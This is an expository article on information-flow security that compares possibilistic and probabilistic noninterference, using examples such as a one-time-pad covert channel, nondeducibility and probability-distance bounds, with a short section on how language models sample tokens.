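# Possibilistic and Probabilistic Noninterference for Randomized Systems

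## Secrets, observers and two kinds of uncertain choice

Noninterference is a formal definition of what it means for a system to keep a secret. A system satisfies it when what an observer sees does not depend on inputs that the observer is not allowed to learn. Those inputs are called secret, or "high", and an observer who sees only public inputs and outputs is called public, or "low". *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea for machines that respond to the same commands in the same way every time. But a program may toss a coin, an operating system may run waiting tasks in an unspecified order, and a language model usually picks its words at random. Researchers have extended noninterference to such systems in two main ways. Possibilistic noninterference requires that the secret not affect which public outputs are possible, and probabilistic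 noninterference requires that it not affect the probability of any public output.

Such a property is needed because programs often have good reason to handle secrets. Jia's *Information Flow Type Systems* introduces the subject with a password manager, which must read passwords and whose developer wants a report when it crashes. If the report contains a password, the secret has escaped. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes tax software that needs a user's financial records to prepare a return and also sends billing data to its vendor. The user cannot easily tell whether the billing data include any of those records. Access control does not help here because it restricts who may read a file but, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, does not limit what a program does with the contents afterwards.

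### Goguen and Meseguer's definition

Goguen and Meseguer, then both at SRI International, model a system as a state machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a fixed starting state. Two functions describe its behaviour. The function do(s, u, c) gives the state that follows when user u issues command c in state s, and out(s, u) gives what user u sees in state s. A history w is a finite sequence of user–command pairs. Write view(u, w) for what u sees once the machine has run through w from its starting state, and purge(G, w) for the history that remains after deleting every command issued by a member of the group G. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ exactly when

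view(u, w) = view(u, purge(G, w)) for every history w and every user u in G′.

So the members of G′ see what they would have seen if the members of G had never touched the machine.

Suppose Alice may handle secret files and Bob may not. Alice creates a secret file named "plan", and Bob then tries to create a file with the same name. If the machine gives Bob an error because the name is taken, his view differs from his view in the purged history, where his command succeeds. Alice therefore interferes with Bob, even though he never reads her file. Goguen and Meseguer conclude that if a file did not exist at the start, and the commands that create, change or delete it do not interfere with a user, the system will always tell that user that the file does not exist.

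The definition applies to groups, which covers users who work together to get a message out. It also applies to particular commands, so a policy can forbid interference through some operations and permit it through others. Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of noninterference assertions. A military-style classification policy, for example, requires that users at or above any given level do not interfere with users below it. They leave aside user authentication and the inference of unauthorized facts from authorized information.

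### The version for programs

*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) applied the idea to programs that start with values in their variables, run, and stop. Each variable is either public or secret, and a memory assigns a value to every variable. In Smith's later wording, a program satisfies noninterference if running it from any two memories that agree on the public variables produces memories that also agree on the public variables, provided that both runs finish. The initial secret values may differ in any way. An observer who reads the final public values therefore cannot conclude anything about the initial secret ones.

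The plainest way to fail is to copy the secret. Let `secret` be a secret variable and `leak` a public one:

```
read secret
leak := secret
print leak
```

Start the program once with the secret equal to 6 and once with 7, everything else being the same. The two runs end with different values in `leak`, and that one pair of runs is enough to show that the program is insecure. A program can also leak without ever copying the secret into a public variable:

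```
if secret is even
  then leak := 0
  else leak := 1
```

Both assignments store constants, but which one runs depends on the secret, so `leak` ends up holding the secret's last binary digit. Researchers call this an implicit flow, whereas copying the secret directly is an explicit flow.

The definition compares two runs because of implicit flows. Sabelfeld and Myers consider a branch on a secret that assigns to the public variable on one side and does nothing on the other. When the secret selects the empty side, the program does not assign to the public variable, so a monitor that checks assignments as they happen has nothing to stop. The observer still learns something about the secret by seeing that the public variable has not changed. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality is a property of the set of possible runs, not of any single run.

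A program also does not leak merely because a secret appears in it. The assignment `leak := secret - secret` always stores 0, so it satisfies the definition of noninterference. The type system of Volpano and colleagues would still reject it, because the rules classify any expression containing a secret variable as secret and forbid storing its value in a public variable. They proved that every program that passes the type check satisfies noninterference, but this example shows that the converse is false.

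Requiring both runs to finish misses some leaks. Smith gives the example of a loop that runs forever if the secret is nonzero and stops at once if it is zero, so anyone who can tell whether the program has stopped learns something about the secret. Running time can also leak information. Another of Smith's programs makes the same number of array updates whatever the secret is, but on one server it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because two arrays kept displacing each other from the processor's fast memory. Such leaks depend on details of the hardware, and most research on programs leaves them out. Unless stated otherwise, the observer below sees a system's outputs but has no clock.

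Here the definition is also limited to confidentiality. The same mathematics applies to integrity, the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted data, if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Volpano and colleagues treat both properties uniformly.

### When one input can give several outputs

A program that ignores its secret and sets `leak` to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin reveals nothing about the secret. But two runs from the same memory can end with different values of `leak`. The program therefore fails the definition, because the runs agree on the public variables at the start but not at the end.

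The problem is in the definition, which assumes that each run has a single result. Goguen and Meseguer's function *do* gives exactly one next state, and Volpano and colleagues use a deterministic language, so one can compare the results of two runs directly. When a program can produce several results from the same memory, the definition must take two memories and compare everything the program may do from one with everything it may do from the other. What it compares depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

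In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong distinguish two kinds of uncertain choice. A program makes a probabilistic choice at random, with given probabilities. The standard example is a coin toss that sets `leak` to 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and those probabilities are part of what the program means. An open choice, which they call nondeterministic, is one to which they are "unable or unwilling to assign probabilities".

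Their example of an open choice is the order in which concurrent tasks run. Suppose two threads, or sequences of instructions, share one memory. One sets `leak` to 0 and the other sets it to 1, so the later write determines the final value. If the programming language allows either order, both 0 and 1 are possible, and nothing more follows from the program text. Assigning each value a probability of 1/2 adds an assumption about the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which thread runs next. A scheduler that always runs the threads in the order listed produces 1 every time. If the scheduler tosses a fair coin, the assumption is correct and the open choice becomes probabilistic. Whether a choice is open or probabilistic therefore depends on how much of the machine the description includes.

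When a program mixes the two kinds of choice, its outputs no longer have definite probabilities. Suppose a program has an open choice between two biased coins, one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and one that gives 1 with probability 0.1. The probability of a 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the program gives no basis for averaging them. O'Neill and colleagues therefore treat every open choice as settled before the program starts. They attach to each run a fixed list of zeros and ones, and the program uses up one entry whenever it reaches an open choice. Given the list, only the probabilistic choices remain uncertain, and each output has a definite probability. As they acknowledge, the method cannot represent an open choice that depends on values the program computes as it runs.

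### Distributions and the distance between them

Once the open choices are settled and the starting memory is given, a randomized program's behaviour is a probability distribution over its possible results. Aldini, Bravetti and colleagues define the observable behaviour of their programs this way in *Two Formal Approaches for Approximating Noninterference Properties*. If several runs lead to the same result, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those runs. The support of a distribution is the set of results with probability above zero.

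O'Neill and colleagues give a small program that outputs 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on whether a secret number is even or odd.

| Secret number | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| odd | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both distributions have the support {0, 1}. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each output, which here is ½ × (0.98 + 0.98) = 0.98. The distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when their supports have no output in common.

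If even and odd secrets are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees one output can guess whether the secret was even or odd with probability at most ½ × (1 + distance) of being right, which is 0.99 for this program. The observer achieves this by guessing "even" on seeing a 0 and "odd" on seeing a 1.

Two output distributions can have different supports even when the distance between them is small. Suppose the program instead always outputs 0 for an even secret, and for an odd secret outputs 0 with probability 0.999 and 1 with probability 0.001. The supports are now {0} and {0, 1}, but the distance is only 0.001, and a guess from one output is right with probability 0.5005. An observer who sees a 1, however, knows for certain that the secret is odd. A distance of zero guarantees equal supports, but equal supports put almost no limit on the distance, as the original program shows.

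### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues a given text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and as Stanford University's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, explains, it generates them one at a time from left to right. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With s(w) for the score of token w, and a sum that runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, it reads

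P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T).

The positive number T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between scores and concentrates probability on the leading tokens, and a large T evens the probabilities out. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these rounded values:

| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
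|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose one token. Plain sampling draws a token at random with exactly the probabilities in the table. An exponential is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary is in the support, however badly it fits. Real vocabularies are large, and the many unlikely tokens together can have enough probability to spoil a text. In an example in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, plain sampling continues a sentence about Paris with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

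Truncation cuts off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 and temperature 1, the toy model chooses A with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269, and C is no longer in the support. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the likeliest tokens until their total probability reaches p, so the number of tokens varies. With p = 0.9, the toy model keeps only A and B at temperature 1, because together they hold 0.910. At temperature 2 they hold only 0.813, so it keeps C as well. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) write in *Text Generation* that a small k produces bland and repetitive text, while a large k produces incoherent text.

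Greedy choice uses no randomness. It takes the highest-scoring token at every step, which here is A at any temperature, so the support contains only A.

Under any decoding rule, the model appends the chosen token to the text and computes new scores for the next step, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the token probabilities at each step, so the model and its decoding rule together define a distribution over complete outputs. When the rule samples, each draw is a probabilistic choice rather than an open one, because the model computes the probabilities and the rule determines how to use them.

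## Comparing which outputs are possible

Possibilistic noninterference compares sets of outputs. Write Out(p, s) for the set of public outputs that a program can produce when its public input is p and its secret input is s. The program satisfies possibilistic noninterference if

Out(p, s) = Out(p, s′) for every public input p and every two secrets s and s′.

If the program makes only probabilistic choices, Out(p, s) is the support of its output distribution. If it has open choices, Out(p, s) contains every output that can result from some way of settling them. The deterministic definition is the special case in which each set has one member. Halpern and O'Neill (2018) explain in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* that such definitions are called "possibilistic" because they consider only what an observer takes to be possible or impossible.

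In the following program, "or" marks an open choice:

```
if secret is even
  then leak := 0 or leak := 1
  else leak := 1
```

The set is {0, 1} for an even secret and {1} for an odd one, so the program fails. An observer who sees a 0 knows the secret is even. If the last line could also produce either 0 or 1, both sets would be {0, 1} and the program would pass. This would be true even if the two branches tossed coins with very different odds, because the definition doesn't depend on how often each output occurs.

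If a program satisfies possibilistic noninterference, any output an observer sees could have come from any secret. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows that removing runs from the program can therefore destroy the guarantee. This matters when an implementer resolves the program's nondeterministic choices, because doing so can remove runs.

### Sequences of inputs and outputs

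The definition above suits a program that reads its inputs once and answers once. An interactive system takes inputs and gives outputs throughout its run, and its traces describe it. A trace lists the inputs and outputs in the order they happen, and the public user sees only the public events in it.

In 1986 Sutherland proposed a condition for such systems called nondeducibility. In the account that Halpern and O'Neill give, a system is a set W of possible worlds, and two functions extract partial information from each world. Let g(w) be what the public user sees in world w, and let h(w) be the part that needs protection. No information flows from one to the other if

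for all w and w′ in W there is a w″ in W with g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′).

Nondeducibility requires that any public view that can occur can occur together with any protected behaviour that can occur. If a program reads p and s once and accepts every pair, the public view is p together with the output, and the protected part is s, then every output in Out(p, s) must also be in Out(p, s′), which is possibilistic noninterference. Nondeducibility is more general because a world can be an entire trace and the analyst chooses what h extracts, usually the sequence of secret inputs.

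Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, argue that nondeducibility stops Trojan horses, which are malicious programs that run with a secret user's access and try to pass what they find to an accomplice. Suppose that a system holds no secrets at the start and creates none itself. If a public user learns a secret fact from it, some secret user must earlier have done something to make that fact true, so the public user can rule out that the secret users did nothing. But under nondeducibility no public view rules out any sequence of secret inputs, including the empty one, so the public user cannot have learned the fact.

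The condition is symmetric in g and h, so McLean objects in *Security Models and Information Flow* that it detects shared information rather than information flowing from secret to public. In his example, a public user enters a number from a fixed set, and the system shows it to a secret user, who must enter a different one. Information passes only from the public user to the secret user, which is harmless, but the system fails the condition because a public 5 and a secret 5 never occur in the same trace. Considering only systems that accept every input at every moment avoids the problem, but McLean sees no reason why a definition of security should require this.

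McLean also points out that protecting secret inputs does not protect secret outputs. For example, a key generator may turn a public seed into a secret cryptographic key. If it also repeats the key on a public channel, it still satisfies noninterference because it has no secret input.

McCullough's generalized noninterference returns to Goguen and Meseguer's idea of deleting events from a history. As McLean states it, one takes any trace the system allows and inserts or deletes secret inputs. The system passes if it also allows some trace that matches the altered one except, perhaps, in its secret outputs, so the gap over secret outputs remains. Generalized noninterference does add a requirement about order, because secret inputs may be inserted at any point among the public events.

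An example from Halpern and O'Neill shows the difference between nondeducibility and generalized noninterference. A system can print one public message, at most once, and never after a secret input has arrived. A public user who has seen the message cannot exclude any secret inputs, since they may all have arrived after it. A public user who has not seen it cannot exclude any either, not even the absence of secret inputs, since the message may not have been printed yet. Nondeducibility therefore holds. But inserting a secret input before the message in a trace gives a trace that the system does not allow, so generalized noninterference fails. The secret user can prevent the message by entering an input before it is printed, although Halpern and O'Neill write that they could not construct a case in which a leak of this kind matters.

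The order of events no longer matters when all users supply an input at every tick of a shared clock. Users can then change the value of a secret input but cannot insert or delete one. In this synchronous setting, generalized noninterference requires that for any two traces the system allow a third with the public events of the first and the secret inputs of the second. This requirement is an instance of Sutherland's condition. McLean also defines a stronger property, separability, under which the third trace must have both the secret inputs and the secret outputs of the second. Separability therefore protects secret outputs too, but it rejects any system that shows public events to the secret user, since the secret user's view then depends on the public one.

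### The one-time-pad program

A one-time pad hides a bit y by combining it with a random bit x that outsiders do not know. The operation is exclusive or, written xor, which gives 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*, described a faulty implementation, which O'Neill and colleagues write as a short interactive program. In simplified form it is:

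```
repeat forever
  x := 0 or x := 1
  show x to the secret user
  read y from the secret user
  print x xor y to the public user
```

Suppose first that the secret user's inputs are fixed in advance. The public output is x xor y, so it can be 0 or 1 whatever the value of y. Over many rounds, any sequence of public outputs is compatible with any sequence of secret inputs, because x can equal the xor of the output and the input in each round. The program therefore satisfies nondeducibility with respect to secret inputs. Halpern and O'Neill show that a close variant, in which the bit shown at one tick masks the input at the next, satisfies generalized noninterference.

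But the secret user sees x before choosing y. To send a bit z, the user enters z xor x. The program then prints x xor (z xor x), and the two copies of x cancel, so the output is z. Three rounds that send the message 1, 0, 1 might go like this:

| Round | Bit to send, z | Bit shown, x | Bit entered, z xor x | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

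The public user receives the whole message but does not know the inputs, which were 1, 1, 0. O'Neill and colleagues observe that z is neither an input nor the initial value of any variable, so keeping all inputs and initial values secret does not protect it.

The program also shows the weak step in the argument about Trojan horses, which is the assumption that the public user reasons only from the set of traces the system allows. Here, those traces rule out no secret inputs. But an accomplice who wrote the Trojan horse also knows the rule it uses to pick its inputs, and can use that rule to work out z from each public output.

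Choosing x with a fair coin, instead of leaving it as an open choice, does not fix the problem. For any fixed y, the output is then 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. After n rounds, every sequence of public outputs has probability 1/2ⁿ whatever the fixed inputs were, so the total variation distance between the output distributions for any two fixed input sequences is 0. But a user who enters z xor x still sends z with probability 1.

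A definition can compare exact probabilities and still accept this program if it varies only fixed inputs. A definition that varies the secret user's rule rejects the program without considering any probabilities, because the only possible public output is 0 under the rule "send 0" and 1 under the rule "send 1". O'Neill and colleagues show that deleting the line that shows x to the secret user, while keeping the fair coin, makes the program secure. The user must then choose y without knowing x, so the output is a fair coin toss under every rule.

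### Protecting the secret user's strategy

A strategy is a rule by which a user picks the next input from what that user has seen and done so far. Wittbold and Johnson introduced nondeducibility on strategies, which protects the secret user's strategy rather than the secret inputs themselves. Halpern and O'Neill's version requires that, for each strategy the system permits the secret user, every public view that occurs in some trace also occurs in a trace where the secret user follows that strategy.

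O'Neill and colleagues bring this definition to programs. Write T(m, u, v) for the set of public traces that a program can emit when it starts in memory m, the public user follows strategy u and the secret user follows strategy v. Partial traces count too, so the set includes what the public user has seen at each stage of the run. The program satisfies the definition if

T(m, u, v) = T(m, u, v′) for every memory m, every public strategy u and every two secret strategies v and v′.

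The strategy condition was first stated for programs that make no random or open choices, and later adapted to both kinds of choice. The one-time-pad program fails the condition when every way of settling x is counted, for the reason already given. A fixed sequence of inputs is a strategy that ignores what the user sees, so the condition covers the comparison of fixed secret inputs as well as all strategies that react to outputs.

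The definition has some less obvious consequences. One concerns programs that may never finish:

```
read x from the secret user
if x = 0 then loop forever
print 1 to the public user
```

If a strategy enters 0, only the empty public trace is possible, but if it enters 5, the trace containing a 1 is possible too. The program therefore fails this definition, although the earlier one accepts it because it compares only runs that finish. This definition also does not treat the initial values in memory as secret. A program that prints one of its initial variables passes, since the secret user can act on the system only through inputs. If the secret user controls an initial value, the analyst must model it as an input.

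Halpern and O'Neill disagree with the view that the one-time-pad program refutes generalized noninterference. They blame a system model that assumes a list of inputs and outputs captures everything relevant about the secret user. If the user's state includes their strategy, and the function h extracts it, then nondeducibility on strategies becomes another instance of the same general condition. The two diagnoses lead to the same test, and in practice someone has to decide to include the strategy among the things to protect.

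Strategies matter only when the program is nondeterministic. Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that for deterministic programs it is enough to model each user as a stream of inputs fixed in advance. Intuitively, once the starting memory and the public user's behaviour are given, a deterministic program's outputs to the secret user depend only on that user's inputs. Any strategy therefore produces a single sequence of inputs, which the user could have written down beforehand. In the one-time-pad program, nobody can write down z xor x beforehand, because the program has not yet chosen x.

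Whether an algorithm can check these definitions depends on the kind of system. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, prove that an algorithm can decide both nondeducibility on inputs and nondeducibility on strategies for systems with finitely many states whose users share a clock. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program in the language of O'Neill and colleagues satisfies their conditions, because it could then also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible. An automatic checker for that language must therefore reject some secure programs or accept some insecure ones.

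### Connecting two secure systems

Replacing the secret user in the one-time-pad program with a machine gives a simple case of McCullough's objection to generalized noninterference. The machine, an encoder, takes two secret bits, x and z, and sends z xor x to a secret channel. It is trivially secure because it has no public output. When the two systems are connected, the one-time-pad program sends x to the encoder and reads the encoder's answer as y. The only remaining secret input is z, and the public output is x xor (z xor x), which is z. Each system satisfies generalized noninterference in the synchronous setting, but the combined system reveals its secret input.

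Brackin and colleagues report that nondeducibility can also be lost when systems that have it are connected. They say this matters in practice because engineers verify only the security-relevant parts of a large system, one at a time, and need the results to hold for the whole. According to McLean, McCullough rejected generalized noninterference because it can be lost in the same way, and favoured restrictiveness, a stronger property that connected systems have if each of them has it.

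In the pad and the encoder, the leak depends on feedback, because x leaves the pad and returns inside y. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way to compose systems with feedback that also preserves it. McLean similarly shows that generalized noninterference still holds when two systems that satisfy it are connected in one direction only, but that with feedback it depends on the particular systems. Separability holds under both kinds of connection. This fits the example, since the pad does not satisfy separability. Once x and y are both known, only one public output is possible.

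### Matching runs step by step

Researchers also use "possibilistic noninterference" for definitions that compare programs state by state instead of comparing sets of observations. These definitions use a bisimulation, which is a relation between states. Two related states must agree on all public data, and each step from one must have a matching step from the other, so that the resulting states are also related. A program passes if every two starting states that agree on public data are related. Some versions require each step to be matched by exactly one step, and others allow several or none.

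The stronger requirement, step-by-step matching, is useful for concurrent programs, where one thread may read shared memory before another finishes. Suppose a thread runs `leak := secret` and then `leak := 0`. The final value of `leak` is always 0, so a comparison of final results accepts the thread. Now suppose a second thread runs `copy := leak` alongside it, where `copy` is also public and `leak` starts at 0. If the second thread runs between the two assignments, `copy` will hold the secret. The possible final values of `copy` are therefore 0 and 5 when the secret is 5, but 0 and 6 when it is 6. Step-by-step matching rejects the first thread on its own, because after its first step, `leak` differs between runs with different secrets.

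But matching can also reject programs that show an observer nothing. O'Neill and colleagues give this example, in which every output is public:

```
read x from the secret user
if x = 0
  then print 0; then (print 1 or print 2)
  else (print 0; print 1) or (print 0; print 2)
```

For every x, the possible public output sequences are 0, 1 and 0, 2, so the program passes a comparison of sets. When x is 0, the program prints 0 before choosing between 1 and 2. Otherwise it chooses before printing anything. After the first output, a run with x equal to 0 can still print either 1 or 2, while any other run can print only the number already chosen, so the two states do not match under bisimulation. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that bisimulation definitions assume a user who can observe a program's internal choices, and that sets of traces suit users who see only inputs and outputs.

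The appropriate definition therefore depends on who or what can observe the system between its outputs. In *Proving Concurrent Noninterference*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow put many of the variants for concurrent programs into one framework. They weigh how much security each variant ensures against how strict its conditions on program text are. A claim that a program satisfies "possibilistic noninterference" is incomplete unless it names the variant.

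### The case for ignoring probabilities

All these definitions apply to systems with unknown probabilities. If a programming language doesn't specify the order in which two threads run, a possibilistic definition requires only the list of orders the language allows. To compare probabilities, an analyst must either assign a probability to each order or repeat the comparison for every way of choosing the order.

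Possibilistic conditions also prevent an observer from ruling out a secret with certainty. Suppose that some public output can occur with secret s but not with secret s′. An observer who sees that output knows that the secret is not s′, and if these are the only two candidates, knows that it is s. Requiring the sets of possible outputs to be equal excludes every such case, however rare the output. The possibilistic test therefore rejects the earlier program, which prints 1 with probability 0.001 if the secret is odd and never if it is even. A test that tolerates small differences in probability may accept that program.

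The same reasoning applies when only one fact needs protection. *A Probabilistic Property-Specific Approach to Information Flow* (Beauquier, Duflot and Minea, 2005) lets the analyst pick a property of traces, such as whether a particular secret event happened. In the qualitative version, a property that has nonzero probability beforehand must still have nonzero probability after anything a public user can observe. This is weaker than hiding all secret behaviour, but it may be enough for some systems.

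McLean says possibilistic models are popular because they are simpler than probabilistic ones, but adds that he is not arguing for their use. Halpern and O'Neill consider the split between possible and impossible too coarse for practice. When assigning exact numbers is unattractive, they suggest using three degrees: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and possible and likely.

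## Comparing how often each output occurs

A system can satisfy possibilistic noninterference and still reveal the secret almost every time. In an example from Halpern and O'Neill, Bob types a word chosen uniformly at random from n words, and the system shows it to Alice. With a small probability e, a cosmic ray strikes during the transmission, and Alice instead sees a word drawn at random from the same n. The set of words Alice could see is therefore the same whichever word Bob typed.

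Let n be 1000 and e be 0.01. Alice sees Bob's word with probability 0.99 + 0.01/1000 = 0.99001, since the random draw sometimes picks it. She sees each other word with probability 0.01/1000 = 0.00001. Before she looks, each word has probability 0.001 of being Bob's. Once she sees a word, the probability that Bob typed it is 0.99001.

The output distributions for two different secrets are also far apart. If Bob's word is "apple" in one case and "river" in the other, the probabilities differ only for these two outputs, by 0.99 each, so the total variation distance is ½ × (0.99 + 0.99) = 0.99. Alice can never be certain of Bob's word, which is all that the possibilistic definition guarantees.

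### Requiring equal probabilities

Probabilistic noninterference compares the output distributions themselves. Write P(o | p, s) for the probability that a program produces public output o when its public input is p and its secret input is s. A program that makes only probabilistic choices and always finishes satisfies probabilistic noninterference if

Probabilistic noninterference requires that P(o | p, s) = P(o | p, s′) for every public output o, public input p and pair of secrets s and s′.

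Probabilistic noninterference requires the total variation distance between the output distributions for any two secrets to be 0. The noisy-word system fails this requirement. A program that ignores its secret and prints the result of a coin toss meets it, although it does not satisfy the deterministic definition.

The definition needs no assumption about how likely each secret is. Halpern and O'Neill point out that these probabilities are often unknown, since people's choice of words varies with their age and the topic. They therefore treat Bob's word as an open choice made at the start and give each word its own probability distribution over what happens next. If a program makes further open choices, O'Neill and colleagues require the probabilities to be equal for every way of making those choices.

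The definition grew out of work by James Gray at the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Probabilistic Interference* (Gray, 1990) presented part of this work at a conference, and a laboratory report (Gray, 1991) gave a longer account. The report describes a machine that remembers the most recent secret input bit and prints a public bit that matches it 95% of the time. Gray proved that this machine satisfies restrictiveness, McCullough's stronger alternative to generalized noninterference, because either output is possible in either state. McCullough had already said that restrictiveness rules out only channels that do not depend on probabilities.

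Gray's remedy, P-restrictiveness, assigns a probability to every step of the machine. For any two states that look the same to the public user, each visible event must have the same total probability of occurring and leading to a state with a given appearance. The example machine fails because it prints 0 with probability 0.95 from one state and 0.05 from the other. The condition also rejects some harmless systems because it matches events one by one, while McCullough's lets a sequence of events match a single event. Gray uses the stricter matching to avoid adding up probabilities over infinitely many sequences.

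O'Neill and colleagues base their version on the one in Gray and Syverson's *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (1998). Gray and Syverson place the system between a secret side and a public side, and assume that programs on both sides cooperate to get information across and have unlimited computing power. Each side follows a strategy, which may be randomized. The secret side may see everything, but the public side sees only the public channels.

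Gray and Syverson then keep the public strategy fixed and vary the secret one. The system satisfies probabilistic noninterference if every event that the public side can recognise within a finite time has the same probability under every secret strategy. Time advances in ticks of the best clock that the two sides share, so a delay that depends on secrets also counts as a leak. Because the secret strategy may react to outputs, the one-time-pad program that shows its random bit to the secret user does not satisfy the definition, even when the bit comes from a fair coin.

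Gray and Syverson prove that their definition is equivalent to requiring that the public side always already know the probability of the next public output, given everything it has seen. If the secret strategy could change that probability, the public side would not know it, and seeing the output would reveal something about the secret side.

### How the two definitions are related

Probabilistic noninterference implies possibilistic noninterference when a program has countably many outputs, meaning that they can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can. For a program without open choices, an output is possible exactly when its probability is above zero. Suppose output o is possible with secret s, so that P(o | p, s) > 0. Under probabilistic noninterference, P(o | p, s′) has the same value, so o is also possible with s′. The same argument with s and s′ exchanged shows that the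 same outputs are possible with both secrets.

The result still holds when some choices are left open. If output o can occur with secret s when those choices are settled in a particular way, then o can also occur with secret s′ when they are settled the same way.

The proof depends on countability because otherwise a possible output can have probability zero. Suppose a system outputs a real number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but for one secret it never outputs exactly 0.5. Leaving out a single number does not change the distribution, so the probabilities are equal, but the sets of possible outputs differ. Halpern and O'Neill exclude such cases by proving the implication under the condition that every situation has positive probability. Real observers do not have this problem because they see only finitely many symbols in a finite time.

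The converse is false, as the noisy-word system shows. Its total variation distance is always 1 − e, but it satisfies possibilistic noninterference for any e above zero and fails only when e is zero. If a cosmic ray strikes once in a million transmissions, the system satisfies possibilistic noninterference even though Alice sees Bob's word practically every time.

### What an observer learns from one output

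Bayes' rule gives the effect of an output on an observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer starts with a probability Q(s) for each secret s, called the prior. After seeing output o, with public input p, the observer's probability for s becomes

Q(s | o) = P(o | p, s) × Q(s) / P(o | p),

where P(o | p) is the probability of the output averaged over all secrets. The same formula holds for any other secret s′, with the same denominator. Dividing one formula by the other removes the denominator:

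Q(s | o) / Q(s′ | o) = [Q(s) / Q(s′)] × [P(o | p, s) / P(o | p, s′)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds between s and s′ after the observation. They equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the output is under each secret.

In the noisy-word system, the likelihood ratio between the word Alice sees and any other word is 0.99001/0.00001 = 99,001. If she considered "apple" and "river" equally likely beforehand and then sees "apple", the odds are 99,001 to 1 in favour of "apple". The other 998 words are each as unlikely as "river", so the 999 alternatives together have a probability of about 0.01.

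Under probabilistic noninterference, every likelihood ratio is 1, so no output changes the odds between any two secrets. Conversely, if an output has different probabilities under s and s′, it changes the odds for any observer who considered both possible beforehand. The definition therefore holds exactly when no observer, whatever their prior beliefs, can learn anything about the secret from the public output. Halpern and O'Neill connect this with Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy for ciphers, which requires the probability of a secret event to be the same before and after the observation.

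An observer can know a likelihood ratio without knowing the prior. Halpern and O'Neill illustrate this with a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so after 20 heads and no tails, the likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million. An observer who initially gave the two-headed coin one chance in a million now considers it slightly more likely than not. An observer with a different prior reaches a different probability from the same evidence. Halpern and O'Neill prove that Gray and Syverson's definition is equivalent to requiring only that the public user obtain no evidence about the secret user's strategy.

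### Allowing small differences

A system may leak a little and still be good enough for its purpose. One way to allow this is to require that the total variation distance between the output distributions for any two secrets be at most some small number d. Equivalently, for every set S of outputs,

P(S | p, s) ≤ P(S | p, s′) + d.

This is an additive tolerance, because changing the secret can add at most d to the probability of any set of outputs.

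Another way is to limit the ratio of the probabilities. For some number r of at least 1, and for every set S of outputs and every two secrets,

P(S | p, s) ≤ r × P(S | p, s′).

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about personal data, uses this bound, with r written as exp(ε). It compares databases that differ in one person's record, so the published statistics reveal little about any one person but may reveal much about the whole group. Noninterference compares every pair of secrets, which is usually a stronger requirement. Under a ratio bound, Bayes' rule implies that seeing one output changes an observer's odds between two secrets by a factor of at most r.

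A ratio bound also limits the distance. Let S be the set of outputs that are more likely under s than under s′, and let a and b be its probabilities under s and s′. The total variation distance is then D = a − b. The ratio bound gives a ≤ rb, and for the remaining outputs it gives 1 − b ≤ r(1 − a). Subtracting b from both sides of the first inequality and 1 − a from both sides of the second gives D ≤ (r − 1)b and D ≤ (r − 1)(1 − a). Adding these gives 2D ≤ (r − 1)(1 − D), so

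D ≤ (r − 1)/(r + 1).

A ratio of at most 1.01 therefore keeps the distance below 0.005. The program that reveals whether a number is even or odd, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, has a largest ratio of 99 and a distance of 0.98, the largest distance possible for that ratio.

A small distance does not limit the ratio. Consider a system that prints its secret once in 1000 runs on average and otherwise prints "ok", which is not itself a possible secret. For secrets s and s′ the probabilities are:

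| Secret | Output s | Output s′ | Output "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 |
| s′ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

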